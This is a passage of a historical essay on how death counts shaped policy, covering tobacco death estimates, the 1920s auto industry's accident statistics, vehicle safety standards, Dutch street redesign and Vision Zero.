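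A smoker who dies at 72 may still have died early. CDC noted in its letter that 33 percent of nonsmokers live to 85, compared with 12 percent of smokers. Levy and Marimont preferred to count years of life lost before 65, which put tobacco fourth among causes of preventable death, behind alcohol, gaps in primary care and injuries. That measure counts no years lost for a smoker who dies at 66. CDC later estimated 440,000 deaths and 5.6 million years of potential life lost, or nearly 13 years per death. That is far less than a typical crash victim loses, but not trivial. The age at which smokers die is a good reason to publish years lost alongside deaths, but it doesn't reduce the number of deaths.

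### Laws before and after the total

In 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress passed a law the next year requiring a health warning on cigarette packs, and another in 1970 banning cigarette advertising on television and radio. Death statistics were essential to the committee's finding. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* describes how epidemiologists had used large, long-term surveys to link the rise in lung cancer deaths to smoking. But they were comparing death rates to establish a cause, not estimating the total number of deaths from smoking. The government's regular estimates of that total probably began in the 1970s, too late to have prompted either law. The American Council on Science and Health wrote in 1999 that the estimates went back more than two decades.

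There is better evidence that a much smaller estimate changed the law. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency declared secondhand smoke a carcinogen and estimated that it killed 3,000 Americans a year. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids said that the report "gave an enormous boost to efforts to restrict smoking". Levy and Marimont agreed, and complained that many state, city and county bans on indoor smoking were a reaction to it. A federal judge ruled in 1998 that the agency had cherry-picked its evidence, but the bans remained in force. The estimate was less than 1 percent of the total for smokers, so its size can't explain the reaction. The victims had not chosen to smoke, which made it difficult to argue that their deaths were their own business.

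Citing the larger estimate did not always win votes. In June 1998 the Senate killed a broad tobacco bill that a Senate committee had approved, even though officials had been citing more than 400,000 smoking deaths a year for some time. Tobacco companies had run television advertisements calling the bill a huge tax increase.

### Lawsuits and leaked documents

The companies instead made concessions in response to lawsuits. In 1996 a Florida jury ordered Brown & Williamson to pay $500,000 to Grady Carter, a former smoker with lung cancer, and $250,000 to his wife, as Reason reported. The Liggett Group, a small cigarette maker, settled with several states suing to recover the cost of treating smokers on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with most states, agreeing to make yearly payments and limit their marketing.

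Internal company papers, some leaked and others obtained through lawsuits, had let plaintiffs prove something that a death estimate can't, which is that executives knew cigarettes killed people and nicotine was addictive while telling the public otherwise. The *Frank Statement*, an advertisement that had reassured smokers, became an exhibit in Minnesota's case, where documents showing what the companies knew made it evidence of deceit.

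Levy and Marimont called the figure of 400,000 deaths the main justification for tobacco regulation and for the wave of lawsuits. That probably overstates its role. The states were suing over medical bills, and they had to estimate smoking's share of those bills because they couldn't identify which heart patients would have stayed healthy if they had never smoked. The attributable fraction was more useful for this than the death total. The documents and the threat of further verdicts better explain why the companies settled when they did, since estimates of the death toll had been available for years.

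### Body bags and Czech pensions

The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation and paid for its "truth" campaign, which put the estimate of smoking deaths into television advertisements for teenagers. In one from 2000, young people piled body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters in New York to represent the people tobacco kills in a day. The government's estimate at the time was about 430,000 deaths a year, or nearly 1,200 a day. Like MADD's comparison with a basketball arena, the bags gave people something to picture, and experiments suggest that people respond weakly to very large numbers.

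Youth smoking fell quickly over the next few years, and evaluators credited the campaign with part of the fall. It is much harder to credit the body bag advertisement in particular, because it was one of many, others attacked the industry's dishonesty, and cigarette prices were rising after the settlement. The decline has continued, and the American Lung Association's *Federal Highlights* gives a smoking rate of 1.7 percent among high school students in 2024.

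Lorillard, another cigarette company, sued the foundation under a clause of the settlement that barred "vilification" of tobacco companies. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. The case was about the tone of the advertisements, not the death estimate.

In 2001 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little calculated for Philip Morris how smoking affected the Czech government's budget. It counted as savings the pensions, health care and housing that the state would not have to provide for smokers who died early. Philip Morris apologized after a public outcry. Economists also study whether smokers impose net costs on other people, and Brookings discussed the question in connection with American cigarette taxes. The Czech calculation was still remarkable for a company that had signed the *Frank Statement*, because the savings depended on smoking killing people early.

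### The official count after the 2025 cuts

In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off the staff of CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which Eriksen had led when he defended the estimate. The office had monitored tobacco use nationwide and coordinated a global survey of young people, according to The Examination's *Trump's cuts jeopardize crucial tobacco trends data in the US and beyond*. In July a federal court temporarily blocked the wider layoffs at the health department, according to the Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*. Gromov's *November Update* (2025) reported that the office was still closed that November. In August 2026, WPTF's *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* listed smoking prevention among the programs that Congress had funded but that lacked staff.

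The cuts removed staff who worked on the research behind the official count, though they did not lower the count itself. Kevin Caron, a researcher who lost his job at the office, told NBC DFW that at least five major tobacco research projects would end unless people continued them in their free time. Some data collection has survived. The national youth survey was to continue under the Food and Drug Administration, and a government survey found that 9 percent of adults smoked in 2025, according to Goodwin (2026) in *Making Americans Smokers Again*.

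CDC did not update its estimate of smoking deaths annually. Major estimates came out in 2008, 2014 and 2024, so people may not notice for a long time if the figure goes out of date. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer was still reporting about 490,000 deaths a year, in line with the 2024 estimate.

Outside researchers can still make their own estimates. In *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA*, Tang, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the lung cancer death rate to measure how much a population has smoked, so they didn't need a smoking survey. To allow for confounding, they counted only half of the extra risk for other diseases. They write that smoking accounted for at least one in seven adult deaths in 2020, while the figure in the government's 2024 report, which includes secondhand smoke, is about one in five. Part of the difference comes from the method, and part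 from the many COVID-19 deaths in 2020. If CDC stops updating its estimate, journalists and lawmakers will have to choose among figures like these.

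## How the car industry took over accident statistics in the 1920s

Unlike cigarette companies, carmakers could rarely dispute that their product had played a part in a death, so in the 1920s they argued about whose fault road deaths were. In 1924 their trade association began collecting accident reports from newspapers, deciding who was to blame, and sending statistics back for the papers to print.

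### Blaming the driver

In *Street Rivals* (2007), the historian Peter Norton puts American traffic deaths between 1920 and 1929 at "probably well over 210,000", three or four times the toll of the previous decade. About three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. Nearly 6,000 children died in car accidents in 1923, according to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Education* (1924).

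Most city people thought anyone, including children at play, could use a street as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. Cities held "safety weeks", with parade floats that portrayed cars as demons and posters of mothers holding limp children. Bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the streets. Local car promoters usually supported the safety campaigns in the early 1920s, even though some displays made cars look murderous.

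The courts mostly sided with pedestrians. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down Joliet's rule that pedestrians must cross at right angles or on crosswalks, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. Charles Price, a safety expert, wrote in 1923 that juries "almost invariably" gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt, and that the average juror wanted the car's owner to pay no matter who had caused the accident. The New York Times argued in 1920 that pedestrians had no legal or moral duty to take "all possible care".

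Norton's evidence here is mostly statements by judges, editors and letter writers, which can't show how many city people agreed with them. The closest thing to a measurement is a referendum in Cincinnati, where a large majority voted against their position.

### The Cincinnati vote

In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring cars to have speed governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's car businesses ran a large, well-funded "vote no" campaign, and on November 6 voters rejected the ordinance by 7 to 1.

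Many of the people who signed the petition can't have voted for the measure. If all 42,000 had, a defeat by 7 to 1 would have required 294,000 votes against, or 336,000 ballots in a city of fewer than 420,000 people, including children. Some signers may have been ineligible to vote, and others must have stayed home or changed their minds. The industry's campaign may explain much of this, but signing a petition is easy, and a governor set at 25 miles per hour would have slowed cars on country roads too. Governors still had support in a 1926 survey, in which 318 police chiefs favored them and 161 opposed them, though the limits the chiefs suggested averaged about 35 miles per hour.

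Norton thinks the Cincinnati vote, more than anything else, taught the industry that it had to fight for the car's place in the city, though the idea predated the vote. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned in 1920 that bad publicity over casualties could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". By September 1923, weeks before the vote, his club was buying space in the Chicago Tribune for a series of "Traffic Talks", which it used to publicize its own finding that reckless pedestrians caused "almost 90%" of collisions between cars and people.

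### The accident news service

The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, took this approach nationwide. George Graham, vice president of the Chandler Motor Car Company, ran its safety committee. He complained that newspapers reported "Automobile Deaths" whether or not the driver was responsible. The Chicago club had paid for newspaper space, but Graham planned to supply newspapers with statistics they would print as news.

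The chamber sent newspapers blank forms, and reporters filled them in with what the chamber considered the essential facts of each accident. According to the newspaper item *Safety on Highways and in Towns Sought*, the papers then sent a weekly summary to the committee's headquarters in New York. The chamber drew its own conclusions about who was at fault, compiled statistics, and sent them back to the papers with suggestions for preventing accidents. The trade magazine Automotive Industries said openly that the aim was to get the press to "treat automobile accidents more fairly than in the past".

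In public the chamber kept an open mind. The newspaper item lists careless driving, poor traffic rules, jaywalking, bad lighting and a lack of playgrounds as causes of accidents, and adds that the weight of each was "yet to be determined" in most places. But in a speech on February 14, 1924, Graham declared that in most accidents "the fault is with the pedestrian rather than with the automobile driver". According to Norton, he said this before the first completed forms had come back. Norton cites only the speech for this, but Automotive Industries had reported the plan just four weeks earlier, so Graham could have seen very few returns at most. (Elsewhere he was more careful, and called it "a fair question" whether drivers were responsible for more than half the cases.)

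Crystal Eastman also had a remedy in mind when she began her Pittsburgh count, but she used her case files to test who was at fault. Graham had already decided what the finding would be, and his organization would classify the cases.

A trade association could do this partly because official records were so poor. The conference's *Appendix to the Report of the Committee on Statistics* (1924) shows how widely state reporting varied. Michigan stopped collecting accident reports in 1924 because no law required anyone to file them. Indiana's highway department thought it recorded every death on state highways, but no more than a fifth of all accidents. New York's reporting law took effect only in July 1924. Connecticut had better records because a coroner's court investigated each fatal crash and sent its findings to the motor vehicle commissioner.

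Better official figures might not have hurt the industry. Massachusetts recorded 582 deaths in 1919 and 578 in 1923, while the number of registered vehicles rose from 247,183 to 577,883. Deaths per 10,000 vehicles therefore fell from 24 to 10, which the state credited to strict driving tests and the wholesale revocation of licenses. Carmakers could have used that rate to argue that cars were becoming safer without blaming pedestrians, but they would have had to accept tougher rules for drivers.

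### Hoover's conference

On December 15, 1924, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, opened the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in Washington. More than 900 people attended, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021). The conference's proceedings (1924) put the 1923 toll at 22,600 deaths, about 85 percent of them from automobiles. They list the chamber and the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organization, among nine national bodies that helped organize and pay for the event.

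Eight committees had spent six months preparing for it. The membership lists in five of their reports, including the *Report of the Committee on Public Relations* (1924), show which committees had members from the industry and the motor clubs.

| Committee | Chairman | Industry and motor club seats |
|---|---|---|
| Public relations | George Graham | Norman Damon of the chamber (secretary); the AAA's general manager |
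| Traffic control | Roy Britton of the AAA | The chamber's Washington representative; the president of Mack Trucks; a vice president of the Chicago Motor Club; others |
| Motor vehicle | H. M. Crane, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers | An AAA secretary; men from Autocar, Waukesha Motor and Pierce-Arrow; others |
| Education | A. W. Whitney of an insurers' association | Graham; a man from Autocar; others |
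| Statistics | W. M. Steuart, director of the Census Bureau | John C. Long of the chamber, one of 19 members |

The industry had the least control over the statistics committee, although Long was secretary of the chamber committee that ran the accident news service. It had the most control over public relations, whose job was to spread the conference's conclusions to towns and cities.

Those conclusions did not match Graham's. Hoover said no single class of traffic could be given the whole blame, and he attributed 35 to 50 percent of accidents to inconsiderate, careless or incompetent motorists. He conceded that some pedestrians were reckless, but told drivers to behave "as if everything else on the road was born foolish". Even the *Report of the Committee on Traffic Control* (1924), produced under the AAA's Britton, blamed "the great majority of accidents" on reckless driving and other flagrant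 disregard for the rights of others.

The conference's recommendations favored drivers more than its diagnosis had. It recommended that cities require pedestrians to keep to crossings and that states stop towns from setting speed limits below 15 miles per hour. In 1906 the typical state limit for cities had been 10. It also called for driving tests, the suspension of bad drivers' licenses, and laws in every state requiring people to report serious accidents to a state agency. It asked manufacturers to improve pedals, brakes and the driver's view, but there would be no federal vehicle standards for more than forty years.

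In 1924, a year after Cincinnati, the *Report of the Committee on the Motor Vehicle* concluded that a practical governor controlling a vehicle's speed "would be desirable". The committee included several men from the industry, so the industry was not united on the question. The full conference adopted recommendations on vehicles that did not include governors.

### Jaywalking in the newspapers

Hoover also told the delegates that more than 200 newspapers were cooperating with "the National Associations" in a daily analysis of local accidents. He was probably referring at least partly to the chamber's service, though he did not name it. If so, the service had spread widely in less than a year.

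In November 1924, New York City's traffic court magistrate, Bruce Cobb, wrote that it had become "the fashion" to attribute 70 to 90 percent of accidents to jaywalking. He suspected that much of this was "a smoke screen" to hide the industry's failings and reduce pedestrians' legal rights, though he admitted he was not sure. He also wrote that accident figures were "a matter of the viewpoint of the statistician".

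Cobb's objection applies to any count of blame. Two people can agree that a car killed a man who stepped out in the middle of a block and still disagree about whether he was careless or the driver was going too fast to stop. Their answers depend on what they think a street is for, and calling him a "jaywalker" implied that it was for cars. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Chicago drivers were using the insult by 1909. In 1915 The New York Times called it "a truly shocking name", but safety campaigns adopted it. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards in 1921 telling people they were jaywalking, and at a New York safety parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

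Norton searched for all forms of the word in five newspapers (The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and The Washington Post). He found 119 articles through 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone.

The jump is large, but the news service may not have caused it. Norton does not report whether these five papers filled in the forms or printed the chamber's figures, and he gives none of those figures. The Chicago Motor Club was already advertising against jaywalking in one of the five, and another was covering a new pedestrian law in its own city. The count would also include articles defending pedestrians against the insult. Norton adds that the number of stories blaming pedestrians without using the word grew at a comparable rate, but he gives no count. He also concedes that the Los Angeles Times may have favored cars because its readers did.

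In Los Angeles, the industry changed the rules for pedestrians mainly by means other than accident statistics. The Automobile Club of Southern California paid for signs prohibiting jaywalking when the traffic code did not contain the term. A traffic commission under Paul Hoffman, Studebaker's top salesman in the region, hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required downtown pedestrians to cross at crosswalks and obey signals. Police at first blew whistles at most offenders instead of fining them, because E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club had found that ridicule worked better than anything else. Other cities copied the code. Norton's account of how the club promoted the ordinance includes radio talks, leaflets and a plan for school tunnels, but no accident statistics.

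### Other explanations

Norton argues that carmakers, dealers and motor clubs deliberately campaigned to redefine the street, and he denies that the change was a natural evolution or a democratic majority's choice. Earlier historians gave more weight to what the public wanted. John Rae wrote of Americans' "love affair with the motor vehicle", and Scott Bottles, in a 1987 book on Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" to favor cars over mass transit. Both were mainly explaining why cars replaced streetcars, so their work does not directly test Norton's argument about pedestrians. But the Cincinnati vote fits their view fairly well, since a large majority sided with the car before the news service existed. Lefferts also remarked that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

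Clay McShane put more emphasis on city planners, who wanted to rebuild downtowns around the car. Peter Baldwin, whose study of Hartford is closer to Norton's account, found that pedestrians gave up the streets under pressure from traffic rules and safety measures.

Part of the change may have come from fear rather than from any campaign. Norton points out that drivers could force people off the road by speed and weight alone, and that parents taught their children to look both ways because they were afraid for them. The chamber's forms and Graham's speech are good evidence that the industry tried to change who was blamed for accidents, but the evidence that its statistics changed many minds is much weaker.

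## From the road toll to vehicle and street standards

By the 1930s American newspapers regularly printed the national total of road deaths, and most people who quoted it wanted motorists to drive more carefully. In their statistics of the 1920s, carmakers had put most of the blame on pedestrians. Now people mostly blamed reckless drivers and still overlooked the design of the car. Congress set no safety standards for cars sold to the public until 1966.

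### Warnings to drivers

The people who compiled the 1934 total of 36,000 deaths thought that reckless driving, mainly speeding, caused more of them than anything else, according to The Spectator's *Road Accidents in America* (1935). A few years later the insurer Travelers published a booklet called "Death Begins at 40", meaning 40 miles per hour. Time's *Transport at 40* describes pages of statistics showing that most fatal accidents happened to experienced male drivers going straight ahead on dry roads in clear weather. (Most driving probably fitted that description too, so without a denominator the figure says little about danger.)

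In "And Sudden Death", published in August 1935, the journalist J. C. Furnas wrote that publicizing the total of 36,000 deaths "never gets to first base" in making motorists feel the risk, so he described the injuries instead. Reader's Digest now has the article online as *A Writer's Desperate Plea Paints a Horrifying Picture of What Really Happens*. Furnas correctly explained that when a car stops dead, the people in it keep moving at the original speed until they hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windshield. Thirty years later, this explanation made up most of the case for redesigning cars, but Furnas used it to urge drivers to "take it easy".

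Deaths kept rising. LaBine, in *Safety Workers Recruit Science In Battle on Highway Fatalities*, reported a record 39,700 later in the decade, though Americans were also driving more. In May 1965 the Canadian columnist Matheson (1965) was still reprinting Furnas to shock careless drivers, in *Flaming Death Waits For Highway Victims*.

The National Safety Council tried to make the road toll seem more urgent by predicting it. Before one Memorial Day, it forecast a record 400 deaths unless every driver and pedestrian accepted "a personal responsibility" to take more care, according to the newspaper item *Honor the Dead. Protect the Living*. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later pointed out that such a forecast could never embarrass the council, which could take a higher toll as evidence that the public needed its warnings and a lower one as evidence that they had worked.

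The National Safety Council still publishes holiday forecasts, now with a method and a margin of error. It predicts the month's deaths and multiplies that number by the share that usually occurs over the holiday. Since 1995, all but three of its Labor Day forecasts have been accurate to within the margin, according to its *Labor Day Holiday Period Estimate for 2025*. That is a good record, but it can't show whether the warnings save lives, because the forecasts are based on past holidays that also had warnings.

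### The second collision

Hugh De Haven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, wanted to know why some people live through impacts that kill others. He studied survivors of long falls and then led research on crash injuries at Cornell. Washington Monthly traces much of what Nader later made public to this research.

A car crash involves two collisions. The car hits something and stops, and then the people inside, still moving at the car's original speed, hit the interior. A body that stops from speed v over a distance d decelerates at an average of v²/2d. At 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second), someone strapped into a car whose front crumples by two feet decelerates at about 15 times the acceleration due to gravity, compared with about 360 times for someone who hits a steel dashboard that gives by one inch. Belts, padding and collapsible steering columns all work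 by increasing d.

An essay from the time of the congressional hearings, Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, attributed a fifth of passenger deaths to impalement on the steering wheel. It attributed three-fifths to people striking the instrument panel, roof or windshield, or flying out of the car. (Furnas had called being thrown clear the best thing that could happen.)

This way of looking at crashes separated the cause of the accident from the cause of the death. A drunk driver could be entirely to blame for hitting a tree, and the manufacturer could still share the blame for his death if the steering column killed him. Arguments about whether drivers or pedestrians caused most accidents had little bearing on whether a dashboard needed padding. Crystal Eastman had reasoned similarly when she asked employers to pay for accidents regardless of fault.

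An analysis by the Bureau of Public Roads also suggested that the campaign against bad drivers had the wrong target. It found that each year's accidents involved almost entirely different drivers, so taking the repeat offenders off the road would hardly change the next year's total.

None of this led quickly to regulation. The insurer Liberty Mutual built prototype safety cars with a Cornell laboratory in 1957 and 1961, and the second had 24 major safety features. The president of General Motors (GM) dismissed people who wanted federal rules for vehicle design as "amateur engineers". Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama got a bill through the House in 1959 and again in 1962, but it did not become law until August 1964 and covered only cars that the federal government bought. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a detailed history of these years, lists the 17 items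 in the first standards under that law, including padded dashboards and seat belt anchorages.

### Nader, General Motors and the Senate

In 1959 Nader, then a young lawyer, published an article called "The Safe Car You Can't Buy." Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, published a similar article the same month, and in 1964 he hired Nader as a consultant at $50 a day. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on November 30, 1965. In the first chapter, he accused GM of selling the Chevrolet Corvair, a car that he said tended to go out of control and roll over. In later chapters, he attacked almost everyone who worked on traffic safety, including the National Safety Council.

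Nader objected to the council's statistics as well as to what it told drivers. He thought it strange that the country relied on a private organization for its accident statistics. He also objected to the council's preferred measure, deaths per mile. That rate fell by more than half between 1940 and the early 1960s, but deaths per 100,000 people fell only from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. The council's statistician replied that the mileage rate measured deaths in relation to exposure.

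Nader also complained that the council did not separate deaths by make and model, so nobody could use its total as evidence against a particular car, as critics of the Ford Pinto later tried to do with their own count. He suspected industry influence. The council answered that the auto and related industries had paid for about 14 percent of its 1965 spending on traffic programs, and that carmakers employed 13 of its 201 directors. Those figures don't establish that the industry controlled the council, though the council's advice to drivers suited manufacturers.

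Senator Abraham Ribicoff had opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965. He used the council's own statistics to warn that deaths, already about 48,000 a year, would reach 100,000 by 1975 if the fatality rate kept rising. His subcommittee held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses over the next year, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Nader testified in February 1966 that even if drivers make mistakes or are drunk, "we should have a second line of defense", meaning a car that protects people when it crashes.

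In early March 1966, newspapers and magazines reported that GM had hired private detectives to discredit Nader. The detectives had asked his acquaintances whether he was anti-Semitic, and the reports alleged that they had also hired women to proposition him. On March 9, GM admitted to a "routine investigation" but denied harassing him. On March 22, its president, James Roche, apologized to Nader and the subcommittee on national television. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives had charged $6,700 and found nothing against him. The publicity made the book a bestseller.

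The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 to 0 on June 24, less than five hours after it reached the floor, according to *This Day In History*. The House passed its version on August 17, by 371 to 0 according to the University of Delaware or 365 to 0 according to the Levin Center.

President Johnson opened his remarks at the law's signing on September 9 with a holiday death count. Over the Labor Day weekend, 29 American servicemen had died in Vietnam and 614 people on American roads, according to the LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966). About 420 people died on the roads in an ordinary three-day period that year. Johnson used the holiday toll to justify rules for carmakers, whereas the council had for years used such tolls to appeal to drivers.

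### Why Congress acted in 1966

The size of the toll can't explain when the law passed. About 38,000 people died in 1961, fewer than in the record year of the late 1930s. The number was also public. Sports Illustrated's *Imperiled Freedom of the Open Road* (1962) reported that more than 100 people died every day, a worse toll than in any single-plane disaster except one. Johnson recalled that he had warned the Senate about "the deadly toll of highway accidents" ten years before he signed the law.

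Road deaths rose by more than a quarter between 1961 and 1965, to over 49,000, just before Congress acted. More unusually, deaths per 100 million miles also rose, from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.7 in 1964. The council's president noted that in earlier years a falling rate had usually outweighed a small rise in deaths. Once both were rising, people who wanted to leave safety to the states and the industry lost their best evidence of progress. The Federal Highway Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* credits the rising toll with exposing the old approach as insufficient. The rise probably deserves more weight than it gets in accounts that begin with Nader.

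The push for a federal law began before the GM scandal. Johnson signaled in January 1966 that he would propose legislation, and both The New York Times and The Washington Post had called for federal action by the start of February. He sent his proposals to Congress on March 2, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. The 1964 elections had given his party its largest House majority since 1936, so some federal law was likely even without the scandal. The law that passed was much stricter than Johnson's bill. GM's disgrace during the legislative process is a plausible reason, but criticism of the industry was already growing. The New York Review of Books traced the revolt back to at least 1958, when John Keats published a book attacking Detroit's cars.

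Crash-injury research and Nader's book mainly influenced the choice of remedy. Rising deaths equally justified stricter licensing or safer roads, and Johnson signed a second law on the same day, the Highway Safety Act, to support state programs of that kind. Without the idea of a second collision, Congress might have passed only the Highway Safety Act.

### How many lives the standards saved

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimated that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, as Collision Repair Mag reported, and brought benefits worth $17.3 trillion at a cost of roughly $1 trillion.

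Like the estimates of smoking deaths, this estimate compares actual deaths with a hypothetical number. An earlier NHTSA estimate shows the arithmetic more simply. *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over Decades* reports that occupants of the average vehicle in 2012 had a 56 percent lower risk of death than occupants of the average vehicle in the late 1950s, and that safety improvements saved 27,621 lives in 2012. Those two figures imply that about 49,300 people would have died in the older vehicles, compared with about 21,700 who did die.

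A cruder method would assume that the death rate per mile had stayed at its 1966 level and count the difference between expected and actual deaths as lives saved. This gives about 3.5 million lives over fifty years, but it attributes to the law lives saved by better roads, better emergency care and the decline in drunk driving. It also doesn't account for the decline in deaths per mile during the decades before federal standards.

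The best-known challenge came from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that people drive more dangerously when a crash is less likely to hurt them. Suppose new equipment cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent. If drivers then crash 25 percent more often, just as many of them die (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The extra crashes also kill pedestrians and cyclists, whom a padded dashboard doesn't protect. Peltzman recalled in Chicago Booth Review (2016) that he had estimated how many people would have died without the regulations, compared this with the actual number, and found no benefit.

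Critics challenged Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to support the predictions on which his conclusion depended. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected to how Peltzman had combined different kinds of deaths. When Robertson adjusted the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped some of the proxy variables, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

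Later tests gave some support to Peltzman's claim that drivers in safer cars take more risks, but little to his conclusion that this cancels the safety gains. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting but had used national or other aggregate data. Such data can't show whether the people who bought safer cars were the ones who began to drive worse.

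Some offsetting is plausible, and NHTSA's total may be too high if it leaves this out. The total may also include the effects of equipment that manufacturers would eventually have installed without the standards. But a complete offset would require a very large change in how people drive, and the studies after 1975 give little reason to think one happened.

### Stop de Kindermoord

About 3,300 people died on Dutch roads in 1971. The population was roughly 13.3 million, so the death rate was about 25 per 100,000 people, almost exactly the American rate in 1964. Sources differ on how many of the dead were children. Streetsblog's *The Origins of Holland's "Stop Murdering Children" Street Safety Movement* (2013) gives 500, while the website Make Tech Easier gives more than 400 under the age of 14. Different age limits may explain the gap.

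One of the children was six-year-old Simone Langenhoff. A speeding driver killed her in October 1971 as she cycled to school near Eindhoven, according to 99% Invisible's *De Fiets is Niets*. Her father, Vic Langenhoff, a senior writer at the newspaper De Tijd, wrote a series of articles, the first headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" ("stop the child murder"). A campaign with that name began in 1972.

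Unlike most of the American totals, the headline counted only children, who were difficult to blame, and the word "murder" implied that someone else was responsible. The count did not determine the remedy, however. Langenhoff first asked for school buses, which would have kept children away from traffic without changing the traffic itself.

Campaigners soon asked for different streets. *Between Protest and Counter-Expertise* (Dekker, 2022) describes how high casualties among cyclists around 1970 led to many local protest groups, whose members became experts on the routes they used every day. *Mobility protests in the Netherlands of the 1970s* (Bruno, Dekker and Lindenberg Lemos, 2021) argues that these movements, working with officials, helped stop a rapid decline in cycling. Child in the City's *Revolutionising urban spaces* credits Stop de Kindermoord with encouraging shared streets, pedestrian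 zones and more provision for cycling. In 1976 the Dutch government adopted rules for the *woonerf*, a residential street where cars must move at walking pace.

The oil crisis, the rival explanation, can't fully account for the rebuilt streets, because the campaign was already under way when the crisis began and many other countries went through it without rebuilding theirs. After Arab producers cut exports in late 1973, the government banned Sunday driving from November 4 to January 6, and people walked, cycled and skated on empty main roads. The ban let the public see streets without cars, and expensive fuel made cycling more attractive.

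Protest alone can't explain the Dutch redesign of streets either. According to Bunk, American residents, mostly women, organized street demonstrations in the 1950s and 1960s that closely resembled the later Dutch ones. They usually asked for stop signs, lights or crossing guards, and their protests did not lead to a national redesign of streets. The Netherlands had an advantage because many people there still cycled. They could use new bicycle routes at once and had a reason to vote for more.

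Dutch road deaths have since fallen to about 600 a year, according to Dutch Reach's *Stop de Kindermoord Protests Led to NL Road Safety*, even though the population has grown by more than a quarter. That is about 3.5 deaths per 100,000 people, a third of the current American rate. Street design doesn't account for the whole decline, because Dutch cars, seat belt use and emergency medicine have improved too. But most of those improvements also reached the United States, so they don't easily explain the gap between the two countries' death rates.

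### Vision Zero

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy with a long-term target of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. It makes the people who design and run the roads share responsibility for reaching that target. As with Nader's second line of defense, the idea is that people will make mistakes, so planners should design streets that make those mistakes survivable. Under this policy, the death count is used to judge how well a government is doing.

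New York City adopted Vision Zero in 2014, and the city counted 205 traffic deaths in 2025, the fewest since 1910, according to SparkyData's *New York's road deaths have fallen for a generation* (2026). In his introduction to the City of New York's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026), Mayor Mamdani writes that the program has "proven" that street design and enforcement can save lives. The new plan includes a 15-mile-per-hour limit at as many as 2,300 school locations.

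The record low is real, but the trend is weak evidence for the program. SparkyData's *New York's roads are safe only by American standards* (2026) shows that the city's fall in deaths began long before 2014, continued through the program's first years and ended in 2018. How well New York appears to be doing also depends on the city it is compared with. In 2022 to 2024, it had 2.8 road deaths a year per 100,000 residents, which was less than half of Chicago's rate but 2.4 times London's, up from 1.3 times London's in 2007 to 2009.

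The total also masks a rise in deaths on motorcycles, mopeds, scooters and bicycles, which held near 51 a year until 2019 and then rose to about 71 in the early 2020s. Police records link the rise to e-bikes, e-scooters and mopeds, which accounted for at most five deaths a year before 2020, 66 in 2023 and 38 in 2025. Newspapers can also misreport even a simple total. The headline of *紐約前3季交通事故死亡67人創歷史新低*, published in October 2026 by the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, gives 67 as the number of traffic deaths in New York in the first nine months of the year, but the article gives 67 as the number of pedestrians killed.

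Other cities have had less success. San Francisco also adopted Vision Zero in 2014 and now has more severe crashes than it did then, as Rudick (2026) reported in *SFMTA Report Shows Higher Number of Severe Crashes Now*. Rudick blames officials who made promises without building enough physical street improvements. Indianapolis has promised to end traffic deaths by 2035, but 23 pedestrians died there in the first nine months of 2026, up from 13 a year earlier, according to Focal News' *Indianapolis Pedestrian Deaths Rise Despite Vision Zero Pledge, New Data Show* (2026). City officials announced a $4 million rapid-response program, although with numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap that wide between two equally dangerous years about one time in seven or eight.

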